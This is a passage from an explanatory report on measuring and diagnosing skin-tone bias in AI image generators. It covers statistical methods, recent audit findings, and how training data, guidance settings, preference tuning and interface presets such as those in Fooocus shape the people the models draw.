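For the first classifier this is (0.164 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), which gives back 0.08. To learn the rates, people have to label some of the pictures by hand, including enough dark faces to test the software on them. So it is practical to have software rate all the pictures and people rate a random sample, plus every picture the software couldn't process.

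### How much a tally can prove

Suppose raters find 8 dark-skinned people in 100 pictures of lawyers. Another 100 seeds might give 5 or 12. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty, and the Wilson interval, named after the statistician Edwin B. Wilson, works well for small shares. With p for the observed share, n for the number of pictures and z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

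(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For p = 0.08 and n = 100, this gives about 4 to 15 percent. If an auditor used the method repeatedly, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the generator's true share. If the batch had contained no dark-skinned lawyers, the interval would run from 0 to almost 4 percent, so their absence from 100 images doesn't prove that the model never draws one. The simpler textbook formula would wrongly give an interval of zero width in that case.

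Precision is expensive. If the share stays at 8 percent, 400 pictures narrow the interval only to about 6 to 11 percent.

The interval covers only the variation between random seeds for one prompt and one set of settings, not rating errors or the effect of different wording. An auditor who pools images from ten occupations can't treat them as one large random sample of jobs, because images from the same prompt tend to resemble each other. It's better to report each prompt separately, then calculate an overall interval by repeatedly resampling whole prompts.

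### Average tone and variety

Average lightness doesn't show how much skin tones vary. If one generator gives everybody a lightness of 55, and another gives half its people 35 and the other half 75, both average 55, but the first draws only one skin tone. Wilson and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL drew darker skin than version 1.5 but varied it less, with the standard deviation of lightness falling from about 11 to 8.

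They also used ΔE, which estimates how different two colours look to a person. Identical colours score 0, and skin tones less than about 5 apart are hard to distinguish. For each prompt, the auditor finds the average skin colour across the pictures, then the average ΔE between that colour and each picture's skin colour. A low result means that the skin tones in the pictures look much the same.

No single number for variety is enough, though. The second imaginary generator has a wide spread but produces nobody with medium skin, which only a count for each tone would reveal. Pooling pictures from different prompts can also mislead. If a model draws all its doctors with light skin and all its cleaners with dark skin, the combined pictures look varied although neither prompt produces any variety.

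### Choosing what to compare the pictures with

Suppose a larger audit finds 32 dark-skinned people in 400 pictures of lawyers, or 8 percent, with an interval of about 6 to 11 percent. The first three shares below are invented. The last is what a fair generator would produce if fairness meant using all ten Monk tones equally, with tones 8 to 10 counted as dark.

| Comparison | Dark-skinned share | Verdict on the generator |
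|---|---|---|
| The country's lawyers | 5% | Shows too many |
| The country's population | 14% | Shows too few |
| The world's population | 25% | Shows far too few |
| Equal shares of the Monk tones | 30% | Shows far too few |

The same pictures support opposite complaints, depending on whether the auditor compares them with the country's lawyers or with its population. The earlier batch of 100 gave an interval of 4 to 15 percent, which was too wide to show whether the generator differed from either group.

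If images were spread equally across a scale's categories, the proportion showing dark skin would depend on the scale. It would be a third on the Fitzpatrick scale, where two of the six types are dark, and a sixth on ITA, where one of the six classes is dark.

Mucher and colleagues compared their pictures with US census figures but don't endorse those figures as a target, noting that only 5 percent of American lawyers are Black. The result depends on the comparison population. One model's large number of Asian faces put it far from the census, though closer to the world's population. The study's summary measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the differences between two sets of shares. If a generator's people are 70 percent light, 22 percent medium and 8 percent dark, and the comparison population is 50, 30 and 20 percent, the differences are 20, 8 and 12 points. Half their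 sum is 20 points, or 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Another drawback of census figures is that they record race, not skin tone. Converting them requires a survey of tones or an assumption about how tones vary within each racial group. Collections of photographs avoid this conversion because software can measure their skin tones the same way it measures those in generated pictures. But Matias and colleagues found few people in the darker half of the Monk scale in the widely used face collections they checked, even those built for testing fairness. A generator could therefore match one of these collections and still draw very few dark-skinned people.

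## What audits have found

Most audited image generators produce light-skinned people by default, including in the newest results. Some versions of Stable Diffusion are a partial exception because they produce darker skin than earlier versions, but the darkest skin appears on people described in the prompt as Black or poor.

### Defaults in recent models

Mucher and colleagues published the most recent large audit in November 2026. They tested Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Each model produced 15,000 pictures from 150 prompts that named a job, place or surname. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then sorted the faces by apparent race.

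All three models underrepresented Black people relative to US census figures. The shortfall was worst for Imagen, which produced only 172 faces that Gemini labelled Black. Imagen fell short of the census for every prompt where the real Black share was above 5 percent, and the largest gaps were for places and surnames where that share was above 40 percent. The people in its pictures also had the lightest skin on average and the least variation in skin tone. Only 40 of its pictures had a skin lightness (L\*) below 40.

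Stable Diffusion 3.5's images were furthest from the census, with an average distance of 0.45 compared with 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen, but they showed the darkest and most varied skin. Faces labelled "Black" had an average lightness of 31.5 in Stable Diffusion, 48.0 in Flux Schnell and 50.1 in Imagen. Imagen generated few Black people, and those it did generate had fairly light skin.

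Gemini's race labels are only roughly reliable. It tended to label some faces Hispanic that the two human reviewers saw as white, so the true number of white faces may be higher than reported. Mucher and colleagues used fast, cheap versions of the models, and the slower versions might behave differently.

The wording of a neutral prompt can greatly change the skin tones a model produces. In Balestri's February 2026 audit, about 71 percent of the faces Gemini Flash 2.5 Image generated for "a person" were Fitzpatrick type III or darker, compared with 31 percent for "a human being". GPT Image 1.5 produced mostly lighter skin for both prompts, with 6 and 11 percent of faces type III or darker, respectively. An auditor who tried only one of these prompts would have misjudged Gemini, but not GPT.

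*BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) used English and German prompts for occupations to test five somewhat older models: FLUX.1-dev, Playground v2.5, DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. It found that all five favoured white skin in both languages, and that in English the bias was worst in FLUX.1-dev and Playground.

Bias may also depend on the type of picture. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) compared 2,400 photos, storyboards and comics from two GPT Image models and two of Google's Nano Banana models. Four of the researchers labelled the pictures by hand. The comics and storyboards were more biased than the photos, and Korean prompts gave more biased results than English ones. The labels cover social stereotypes in general, so the study doesn't show whether skin gets lighter in comics. But nearly all skin-tone audits use portraits, and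 their results may not apply to picture books.

Patient Care Online reported on a study of 4,000 AI pictures, generated in mid-2024, of people with various skin conditions. The pictures under-represented darker skin compared with the US population, and many didn't show the condition correctly. A medical student who learned from them would get little practice recognising a rash on brown or black skin.

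### Systems that nobody seems to have audited

Companies release image models faster than researchers audit them. By December 2026, a blog comparison by the software maker Meow Apps (2026) listed GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1 among current models. Web searches found no skin-tone audit of either. Several slightly older systems have had related tests, but none of those tests measured the skin tone the systems produce by default.

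| System | Default skin tone | Related tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | Measured by Balestri | Attractiveness; comics and photos |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (the original Nano Banana) | Measured by Balestri | Skin tone by job and income |
| GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2 | No audit found | Stereotypes; attractiveness; comics and photos |
| Nano Banana Pro | No audit found | Attractiveness; comics and photos |
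| Qwen-Image | No audit found | Stereotypes; attractiveness |
| FLUX.2 | No audit found | Attractiveness |
| GPT Image 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1 | No audit found | None found |

Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems, including FLUX.2, Qwen-Image and GPT Image 2, for *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, a study of attractiveness. Some of their prompts named no racial or national group. They estimated the lightness of the skin in the pictures, but used it only to adjust their results on attractiveness. Tallying the systems' default skin tones might take little more than a new calculation on the same pictures.

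### Asking for someone the model doesn't usually draw

*IMPLICIT-Bench* tested whether users can reliably override a skewed default, using 1,831 scenes each described in three ways. For example, one prompt asks for a person sprinting on a track, a second for a Black person sprinting, and a third for a white person sprinting. The second prompt matches a common stereotype and the third contradicts it. Other scenes involve gender, religion, age or profession.

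Qwen-Image, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, generated three pictures for each prompt. In 765 scenes, all three pictures for the neutral prompt showed the stereotype. When the prompt for one of these scenes asked for the stereotype, the model produced it 97 percent of the time. When the prompt asked for the opposite, the model produced that 54 percent of the time and the stereotype 31 percent of the time. Stable Diffusion 3 did worse in scenes where its neutral pictures were just as consistently stereotyped. It produced the stereotype for 96 percent of the requests for it, and the opposite for 38 percent of the requests for that.

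The benchmark includes only scenes where Qwen-Image's neutral pictures already leaned towards a stereotype, so these percentages don't apply to prompts in general. They also don't give a success rate for requests for dark skin, because they pool many kinds of stereotype and, as the sprinter shows, a racial stereotype can favour dark skin. Still, they suggest that naming a skin tone may work least well in the scenes where users most need it. For example, all four models tested produced a white couple when the prompt described a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony without mentioning race, so a couple who weren't white would have to ask for a picture that looked like them.

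Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21 percent of the neutral requests, mostly ones about race, religion or profession, compared with 0.3 percent for GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average stereotype score of the four models, but that score covers only the pictures it produced.

### How generators draw darker-skinned people

An image generator can produce many dark-skinned people but give them similar faces. Mucher and colleagues used face-recognition software to compare pictures within each racial group, and in all three models the Black-labelled faces resembled one another more than faces in the other groups did. In Imagen, faces with a lightness below 40 had an average similarity of 0.41, against 0.18 for faces between 40 and 55. Flux Schnell showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The Imagen result rests on the same 40 dark-skinned pictures, and face-recognition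 software may be worse at telling dark faces apart.

Alvero and colleagues compared how attractive AI image generators make people of different groups look. They asked each system for people in eight jobs, naming a sex and one of 14 racial, ethnic or national groups, and never mentioned looks. Software trained on people's attractiveness ratings then scored the faces. In all 27 systems, faces from prompts for white people scored higher on both main measures than faces from prompts for Black or Nigerian people. On one measure, which runs from 1 to 5, the average gap between white and Black faces was 0.61. FLUX.2's gap was 1.09, about twice that of FLUX.1-dev, and Qwen-Image's was 0.91.

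The scoring software is probably biased against Black faces to some extent, but the gap was only 0.23 when it scored photographs of real people, so the generators seem to add bias of their own. Skin colour alone doesn't explain the difference. After Alvero and colleagues adjusted for skin lightness, apparent age, hair, make-up and dozens of other features, 77 percent of the gap remained. The scores correlate only moderately with human opinion (0.48 for that measure), so the order of the groups is better supported than the exact size of the gaps.

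AI-generated faces may also affect how people judge one another. In a hiring experiment with 570 US adults, participants who had first seen especially attractive AI-generated applicants recommended 72.5 percent of the real applicants for interview, while those who had seen only real faces recommended 77.4 percent. The experiment didn't compare skin tones. Because its AI faces were chosen for their looks, ordinary output might have less effect.

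In a 2024 investigation cited by Wilson and colleagues, Tiku and Chen found that only 9 percent of the images that Midjourney, DALL-E and Stable Diffusion produced for "a beautiful woman" showed someone with dark skin.

### Stigma and skin tone in Stable Diffusion

Wilson and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of how skin tone changes between versions of one model. They used a list of 93 stigmatised identities that Pachankis and colleagues compiled in 2018, which includes seven racial and ethnic groups, along with illnesses, disabilities, religions, drug use, poverty and a criminal record. Wilson's team generated 50 pictures of each identity with each of Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL, almost 14,000 in total. They also generated pictures of "a person" with no stigma mentioned.

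The figures for XL's skin tones, 13.53 percent darker and 23.76 percent less red, compare them only with version 1.5, although the paper's abstract says "than previous models". About three quarters of the darkening had already happened in version 2.1. Most of the loss of redness came with XL. The average lightness figures show where the darkening was greatest:

| Person in the prompt | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 | XL |
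|---|---|---|---|
| No stigma mentioned | 66.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| All 93 stigmatised identities | 66.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| The seven racial and ethnic groups | 62.2 | 54.8 | 48.9 |
| Working class or poor | 61.2 | 52.9 | 38.1 |

The first row is fairly encouraging. When the prompt mentioned no stigma, XL drew people with medium skin, where version 1.5 had drawn light skin. On average, XL drew people with a stigmatised identity only slightly darker than people with no stigma mentioned. But the gap was much larger for particular prompts. Version 1.5 drew a poor or working-class person less than 6 points darker than an unspecified person, while XL drew them 20 points darker. Each poverty figure comes from one prompt with at most 50 pictures, so the exact numbers could shift, but a change that large is unlikely to be chance.

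Darker output is therefore not automatically better representation. Suppose a charity and a bank both illustrate their websites with XL. The charity asks for poor people and gets dark-skinned ones, while the bank asks for "a person" and gets someone much lighter. The two websites show more dark-skinned people than they would have with version 1.5, but visitors also learn to associate dark skin with poverty. An audit that reported only average lightness would record an improvement. The loss of redness may add to the harm, since research cited by Wilson and colleagues shows that people with yellower skin are more likely to face discrimination.

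Skin tone also changed sharply in images generated from prompts for Black or African American people, with average lightness falling from 45.9 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 32.7 in XL. Black people's skin tones vary widely, so a model that gives nearly all of them very dark skin is producing a stereotype. The newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 may do the same. Mucher and colleagues measured an average lightness of 31.5 for that model, although they used different prompts.

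XL's skin tones were also about 30 percent less varied than the earlier versions'. Their spread of lightness was 19 to 32 percent narrower than in three collections of photographs of real faces, which themselves include too few people with dark or yellowish skin. In about 67 percent of XL's pictures of stigmatised people, the skin tone was so close to the average for the same prompt that a viewer might not notice the difference. The figure for the earlier versions was around 30 percent.

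Two of the paper's other conclusions are weaker. Wilson and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion makes racial and ethnic groups look more uniform than other people. That holds for versions 1.5 and 2.1, but in XL the racial and ethnic prompts produced slightly more variety than the prompt for an unspecified person. They also argue that the model assigns multiracial people to their more stigmatised group, because images of them in versions 2.1 and XL had an average lightness below 60, the cut-off for dark skin. Images of an unspecified person also averaged below 60 in both versions, so an average below the cut-off is weak evidence for this claim on its own.

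### What has changed since 2023

Four audits from 2023 raised many of these issues with early versions of Stable Diffusion. In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man*, Ghosh and Caliskan examined the model's images of "a person". According to Balestri's summary, the images most resembled light-skinned Western men and least resembled non-binary people and people from outside the West. When Balestri gave neutral prompts to two newer models, GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini, nearly all the people in the images were still white, but the gender balance varied. GPT Image 1.5 drew men 71 percent of the time, while 94 percent of Gemini's people were women.

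In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2023), Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of ten prompts. The prompt "a poor person" tended to produce people with dark skin, and prompts that asked for a picture that went against a stereotype often still produced the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues later found a much stronger link between dark skin and poverty in Stable Diffusion XL than in the two earlier versions, and *IMPLICIT-Bench* measured how often requests against a stereotype fail.

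*Stable Bias* was a broader audit, with 146 prompts and 30 pictures for each. It found that Stable Diffusion 2.0 had slightly worse gender bias than 1.5 and produced less varied pictures. Skin-tone variety seems to have fallen later, since Wilson and colleagues found about as much of it in version 2.1 as in 1.5, but much less in XL.

Bloomberg's analysis, by Nicoletti and Bass, is probably the best known outside research. They generated 300 pictures for each of 14 jobs, and more from prompts such as "drug dealer" and "terrorist". The pictures mostly showed people with light skin in well-paid jobs, and darker skin was more common in low-paid jobs and in the pictures of criminals. Human raters judged the skin tones by eye. Mucher and colleagues say in one place that Bloomberg used the Fitzpatrick scale and in another that it used the Monk scale, so anyone who wants to repeat the analysis would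 need to check the original.

The link between pay and skin tone has reappeared in newer commercial systems. In portraits of people in 210 occupations, prompts that mentioned a high income consistently produced lighter skin, and the shift was larger in Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT-5 Image-mini than in Grok-2 Image. Mucher and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the skin lightness of Flux Schnell's Black-labelled workers and typical earnings in their jobs, but this test was narrower because it compared only Black-labelled workers with each other. If a model drew mostly white executives and mostly Black cleaners, pay and skin tone would be strongly linked across all its pictures, even if the few Black executives were no lighter than the Black cleaners.

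### Do the models amplify bias?

Several of these papers say that image generators amplify bias, meaning that the generated pictures are more skewed than whatever they are compared with. If they are compared with the training pictures, a serious objection is that people write captions differently from prompts.

Caption writers often mention features that seem unusual and leave out ones that seem ordinary. Suppose the training data has 1,000 pictures with "doctor" in the caption, and 200 of them show a dark-skinned doctor. The captions for 120 of those 200 mention race, as in "a Black doctor", while only 20 of the other 800 do. Among the 860 captions that don't mention race, 80 go with a dark-skinned doctor, or about 9 percent. If a user types "a doctor" and the model generates a dark-skinned doctor 9 percent of the time, it is reproducing the share in its training data for captions like that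 prompt. Comparing its output with the 20 percent share across all 1,000 pictures would make it look as though training had more than halved the share of dark-skinned doctors.

*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) tested this explanation for gender and occupation in Stable Diffusion. At first the model seemed to exaggerate the imbalance in its training data. When the researchers excluded captions that mentioned gender from the comparison, the model did not amplify the bias. Amplification was minimal when they used the training captions themselves as prompts, which removed any difference in wording.

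The objection therefore holds for gender, at least in the model tested. Nobody seems to have run the same test for skin tone. The result might well be the same, since caption writers also tend to mention race mainly when a person isn't white. Wilson and colleagues' comparison with photographs of real faces can't settle this, because Stable Diffusion wasn't trained on those collections.

Whether the network or the captions cause the exaggeration makes little difference to users, who will keep typing "a doctor" and getting the narrower range of doctors that goes with plain captions. It matters more to developers, because rewriting the captions could help if they are responsible, but if the network itself exaggerates patterns, even a perfectly balanced set of pictures might not be enough.

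Comparing the images with the real population avoids the problem of captions, and the results are mixed. Black people are much scarcer in Imagen's images than in the jobs and cities depicted. But for software developers, all three models that Mucher and colleagues tested came close to the census, which records few Black or Hispanic people in that job. *BAFIS* compared five models with German employment statistics and found no overall increase in gender bias. Some models can fairly be said to amplify bias on some prompts, but the claim is unclear unless the comparison is stated.

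### What users notice

Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users and found problems that a skin-tone count would miss. One Pakistani woman saw mostly rural people in the pictures of her country. The skin tones in them might have been plausible, so measuring colour would not reveal the problem. A count would also miss the sexualisation of Venezuelan women in the pictures, because it would record only whether their skin was light, medium or dark.

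Users can also tell which groups are missing. The woman from an Indigenous community in Bangladesh knew that her people weren't in the pictures, but an auditor in another country might see a reasonable range of brown skin and not notice their absence. Adding more tones to the scale wouldn't reveal it. The auditor would need to show the pictures to people from the places named in the prompts and ask who should be in them.

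Fourteen people are too few to show how common a problem is, and they were looking at an old model. Their accounts are most useful for deciding what to count next. For example, if several users say the model makes everyone from their country look poor, an auditor can generate a few hundred pictures and have people from that country rate the clothes and houses as well as the skin.

*GLEaN*, by Ding, Bent and Wendell, presents audit results for people who don't read tables of lightness values. It combines many pictures for the same prompt into a single composite portrait, and covers 40 social identities and occupations. In a study with 291 people, the portraits conveyed the biases as well as tables of data did, and viewers needed much less time. A composite hides variation among the pictures, so it works best alongside a count.

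## Finding which part of the tool causes the exclusion

An audit can show that a tool rarely draws dark-skinned teachers without showing why. The training pictures may include few of them, later tuning may have made the people the model draws look more alike, or the interface may add hidden words to the prompt, for example through a preset. The cause matters because a user can switch off a preset in seconds, but only someone with the training data and a lot of computing power can retrain a model.

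### Training pictures and captions

Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on pictures from the web and the descriptions websites attach to them. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find and label almost 200 million people in one of LAION's collections of such pictures. The software classed about 28 percent of them as White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black. It left more than half of the people without a race label, so White people made up over half of those it assigned a race.

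Girrbach and colleagues searched the collection for captions containing any of 63 words related to crime. In the pictures with those captions, the share of Black people was 51 percent higher than in the whole collection, the share of Middle Eastern people was 206 percent higher, and the share of White people was 22 percent lower. A network trained on these pictures and captions could learn to darken a person's skin when the prompt mentions a crime.

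The evidence that the models pick up these patterns is stronger for gender than for race. Girrbach and colleagues took more than 2,000 words, such as "sailor", and compared the share of women in the captioned pictures for each word with the share in pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 generated. The captioned pictures accounted for about 64 percent of the variation in gender balance between words. The result for race was inconclusive, because too few of the pictures for each word showed people who weren't white. The usual explanation for light skin, biased training data, is therefore plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the skin-tone bias it explains.

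### Filters on the training pictures

Developers discard some pictures before training. A model trained on few pictures of something will usually draw it badly, even if the interface accepts every prompt.

For example, The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, to limit the model's ability to produce them. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the aim was to prevent images of child abuse, since an open model that could draw both children and sexual content could combine them.

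A filter like this could change the mix of skin tones if it wrongly rejected harmless pictures of some people more often than others. Suppose that 10 percent of harmless pictures show dark-skinned people, and that the filter rejects 15 percent of those but only 5 percent of the rest. Dark-skinned people would still appear in about 9 percent of the remaining pictures. That overall drop is small, but the drop could be much larger for a subject on which the filter makes most of its mistakes.

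No study seems to have tested whether the 2.0 filter changed skin tones. Wilson and colleagues found darker skin in version 2.1 than in 1.5, but the filter may not be the cause, because Stability AI had also replaced the text encoder.

Users had the same problem with artists' names. When "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" stopped working, some concluded that Stability AI had removed Rutkowski's pictures. Mostaque said it hadn't and blamed the new encoder, because OpenAI's encoder had learned from many more pictures of artists' work and celebrities than LAION's replacement had. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology* (Meyer, 2022) attributes the two changes to the same separate causes. Mostaque had a legal interest in how people understood the change, but his explanation is reasonable, and a user couldn't have checked it by comparing only the old and new versions.

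Some filters select for beauty instead. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor scores pictures by how attractive people are likely to find them, and developers can use these scores to choose training data. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested the predictor on 100 celebrity portraits, using software to change 40 features one at a time. The score rose most consistently with blonder hair (correlation 0.37) and a pointier nose (0.35). These correlations are modest, and they saw no clear pattern in the features that raised the score, but selecting millions of pictures this way could still remove some kinds of face more than others.

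### The text encoder and the guidance scale

The text encoder can affect skin tone through what it associates with a word. Kim, Kim and Baik (2026), in *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization*, adjusted only the numbers that represent the prompt in Stable Diffusion and got a more even mix of races and genders. Those numbers can therefore influence who appears in an image, but the encoder may not have caused the original imbalance, since a change at one stage can compensate for a fault at another.

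Prompt length can also cause a problem at the encoder. Programs that follow Hugging Face's guide cut off anything beyond 77 tokens, so if a user puts "with dark brown skin" at the end of a very long prompt, the model may never receive it. Other programs split long prompts into pieces and encode each one. Moving the phrase to the beginning is a quick way to check whether length is the problem.

The guidance scale, g, can exaggerate whatever the model associates with the prompt. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes guidance as approximately equivalent to drawing from a sharpened set of probabilities. With g defined as in Hugging Face's guide, this is

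chance of a picture ∝ chance without a prompt × (how well the prompt fits the picture)^g

where ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose that, without a prompt, 20 percent of a model's people have dark skin, and that the model treats "a doctor" as fitting a light-skinned person 1.5 times as well. With g at 1, dark-skinned people make up 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1.5), or 14 percent, of the doctors. Raising g to 3 replaces 1.5 with 1.5³ and cuts the share to 7 percent, and at 7.5 it is about 1 percent. If the prompt were "a poor person" and fitted dark-skinned people 1.5 times as well, the same increase from 1 to 7.5 would raise their share from 27 to 84 percent. Real models don't follow the formula exactly, but it shows how a weak association can become a very strong one.

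Tests on real models support the general idea, though mostly for gender. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) found that the share of women FLUX.2 drew for an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across five guidance settings. Most of the variation occurred at the lower settings, so raising guidance from 7 to 9 might do very little. *PopAlign* (2024) found that higher guidance made the people in Stable Diffusion XL's images less diverse when the prompt named no identity.

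### Tuning on pictures that people prefer

After the main training, developers often tune an image generator to produce pictures that people like. They collect people's choices between pictures, train a reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the generator so that its pictures get higher scores from the reward model.

People's choices between pictures depend partly on who is in them. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. They tended to rank faces higher if they found them attractive, even when told to judge only image quality. Four of the five preference-trained reward models in the study had learned the same bias, and their scores tracked attractiveness more closely than they tracked any of the other 39 features.

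To see how this affects a generator, Mannering and colleagues used a reward model called PickScore to tune a small model that draws only faces. They generated 1,000 faces before and after tuning, using the same seeds. Faces that a classifier had labelled non-white often became white, and many people also became younger and more feminine. The model takes no prompt, so prompt wording can't have caused the change. A test can miss this problem if the model produces only white faces to begin with. In a second experiment, with the text-to-image model PixArt-α, every face was white both before and after tuning, so the test could not show whether tuning makes darker faces white.

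*Bias at the End of the Score* found a larger effect with a different method. Its researchers started with pictures of people from particular racial groups, paired them with prompts that didn't mention race, and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise the reward score. After this was done with two reward models, ImageReward and HPS, a classifier labelled more than 80 percent of the pictures of Black people as White. The generator's weights never changed, so this measures the effect of the reward models themselves, and ordinary tuning may have a weaker effect.

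Attractiveness probably isn't the whole explanation. Of the five preference-trained models in Mannering and colleagues' test, ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness, yet it was one of the two that most often turned Black people white. It penalised narrow eyes more than any other feature. Pale skin was among the 40 features tested but wasn't in the top five for any reward model, perhaps because most of the celebrities in the portraits had fairly light skin.

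### What the interface adds

A community checkpoint is a version of a model that someone has trained further, often to get sharper photographs or a particular drawing style. The added training images could make its default skin tone lighter or darker. Audits of Stable Diffusion XL don't show how the many checkpoints based on it behave, and web searches turn up no skin-tone measurements for the popular ones.

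A single preset may select a checkpoint, set the guidance scale, add text to the prompt and fill in a negative prompt. Automatic prompt expansion uses a language model to write extra words for each prompt. Some companies use a similar method to make their pictures more diverse, but an expansion that adds "elegant" and "gorgeous" could make them less diverse.

A negative prompt replaces the empty text in the guidance formula. The program pushes the picture away from whatever the network associates with the negative prompt. A higher g pushes harder, and at g = 1 the negative prompt has no effect. If a preset's negative prompt includes "dark" to prevent gloomy lighting, it may also make dark skin less likely, because the word alone doesn't distinguish lighting from skin tone.

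Blocked words can be harder to notice. If a service refuses a prompt, the user sees an error. But a service could also delete "Black" from "a Black doctor" and send the rest. The user would then get the model's default doctor and reasonably conclude that the model couldn't draw Black people. If the program lets users set the seed, they can test for this by generating "a Black doctor" and "a doctor" with the same seed. Identical pictures would strongly suggest that the word never reached the model.

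### Changing one part at a time

The checker first reproduces the reported problem with the same program version, checkpoint and preset. They then change one part, generate the pictures again with the same prompt and seeds, and restore that part before changing another, so that the effects of the changes don't mix.

*Debias Anything (2026)* arranges its pictures with one seed per column and one setting per row, so the reader can compare the same picture across settings. In six pictures of doctors, its correction turned two men into women and left a woman who was already there unchanged. Percentages alone wouldn't have shown which people changed.

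The checker can't test every part of the tool separately. Swapping checkpoints changes the training data, filtering and tuning together, and sometimes the text encoder too. To isolate the effect of tuning, the checker needs versions of the same model from before and after it. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) does this for reward models, comparing three of them with CLIP, the model all three are based on. With most commercial services, the checker can change only the prompt and a few settings, and may only be able to conclude that the cause lies somewhere between the text box and the picture.

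The following example and its numbers are invented. An update to an interface replaces checkpoint A with checkpoint B and changes the default preset from Plain to Studio. Users complain that dark-skinned people have almost disappeared from the images, and many blame the new checkpoint. A tester runs the prompt "a teacher" with seeds 1 to 200 on all four combinations of checkpoint and preset, and raters count the dark-skinned teachers.

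| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain preset | 44 of 200 (22%) | 42 of 200 (21%) |
| Studio preset | 16 of 200 (8%) | 14 of 200 (7%) |

The users are right that the share fell from 22 to 7 percent, but they blame the wrong part of the tool. Changing only the checkpoint moves the share by one point, while changing only the preset moves it by 14. Comparing just the old and new defaults couldn't have shown which part caused the drop.

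The shared seeds make the result for the preset stronger. With checkpoint B, 31 seeds gave a dark-skinned teacher only under Plain, and 3 gave one only under Studio. The other 166 didn't change category. If the preset had no effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 31 to 3 would occur less than once in a million tries. The checkpoint result is less certain, because 200 pictures per checkpoint are too few to rule out a difference of several percentage points.

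The checker then examines the Studio preset, which adds "professional studio portrait" to the prompt, sets the negative prompt to "dull skin, dark, harsh shadows", and raises the guidance scale from 4 to 7. The checker undoes each change separately, still using checkpoint B.

| Change to the Studio preset | Dark-skinned teachers |
|---|---|
| None | 14 of 200 |
| Remove the added prompt text | 17 of 200 |
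| Return guidance to 4 | 23 of 200 |
| Remove the negative prompt | 37 of 200 |

The negative prompt accounts for most of the loss. The three improvements add up to 35 pictures, more than the 28-picture gap between the presets, because the causes overlap. Higher guidance strengthens the negative prompt, so undoing either one reduces the same effect. The checker can now remove the negative words one at a time. If deleting "dark" brings back nearly all the missing teachers, the maintainers can quickly fix the preset by removing that word.

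Before reporting the result, someone should check the pairs of pictures to see whether brighter studio lighting led raters to label the same person "dark" in one picture and "medium" in the other.

### The complaint about Fooocus

Fooocus is a free interface to Stable Diffusion XL, designed to produce good pictures with little adjustment. In a thread called *Fooocus* on the discussion site Tildes, a user complained that almost everyone in the project's sample pictures was white, even though the prompts were generic. The only exceptions were an Asian woman and a man who looked Middle Eastern. The user blamed biased training data, and another agreed, adding that the software was "simply a user interface".

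According to its documentation, the interface also has several default settings that could affect the people in its pictures. A copy of the Fooocus project description lists a different default checkpoint for each of three presets: Juggernaut XL for general use, Realistic Stock Photo for photographs and Anima Pencil XL for anime. Stable Diffusion Art's tutorial *Fooocus* describes Juggernaut as a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion XL.

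Fooocus also adds words to prompts. Its default style, "Fooocus V2", does this with GPT-2, a small language model. In the tutorial's example, it added about 30 words and phrases to "a dragon, snow, moon", including "attractive", "elite" and "gorgeous". Tiku and Chen found that three other generators seldom gave "a beautiful woman" dark skin, so adding similar words to "a woman" could plausibly make her skin lighter in the results.

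The other default styles contain fixed text. "Fooocus Sharp" adds "moody" and "gorgeous", among other words, and "Fooocus Enhance" puts "ugly", "poorly lit" and "bad shadow" in the negative prompt. None of this text mentions a race or skin tone. The photographic preset's negative prompt includes "big nose", which is more suspicious. Replicate, a website that runs models for its customers, hosts a version with the same wording. Pushing the model away from big noses could make some ethnic groups appear less often in the images, although nobody seems to have published a test of this.

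Some of the settings might have the opposite effect. Fooocus's general preset uses a guidance scale of 4 and the photographic one uses 3. Both are well below the 7.5 in Hugging Face's guide, and lower values should allow more variety. "Moody" could darken the lighting and make skin measure darker without changing the person.

To find the cause, a checker would first need to know which version and preset were used for the sample pictures. According to Fooocus' *update_log.md*, the three default styles became standard in version 2.1.741, and later releases replaced some default checkpoints. Versions 2.1.825 to 2.1.839 changed the calculations slightly, so an old seed may not reproduce an old picture exactly.

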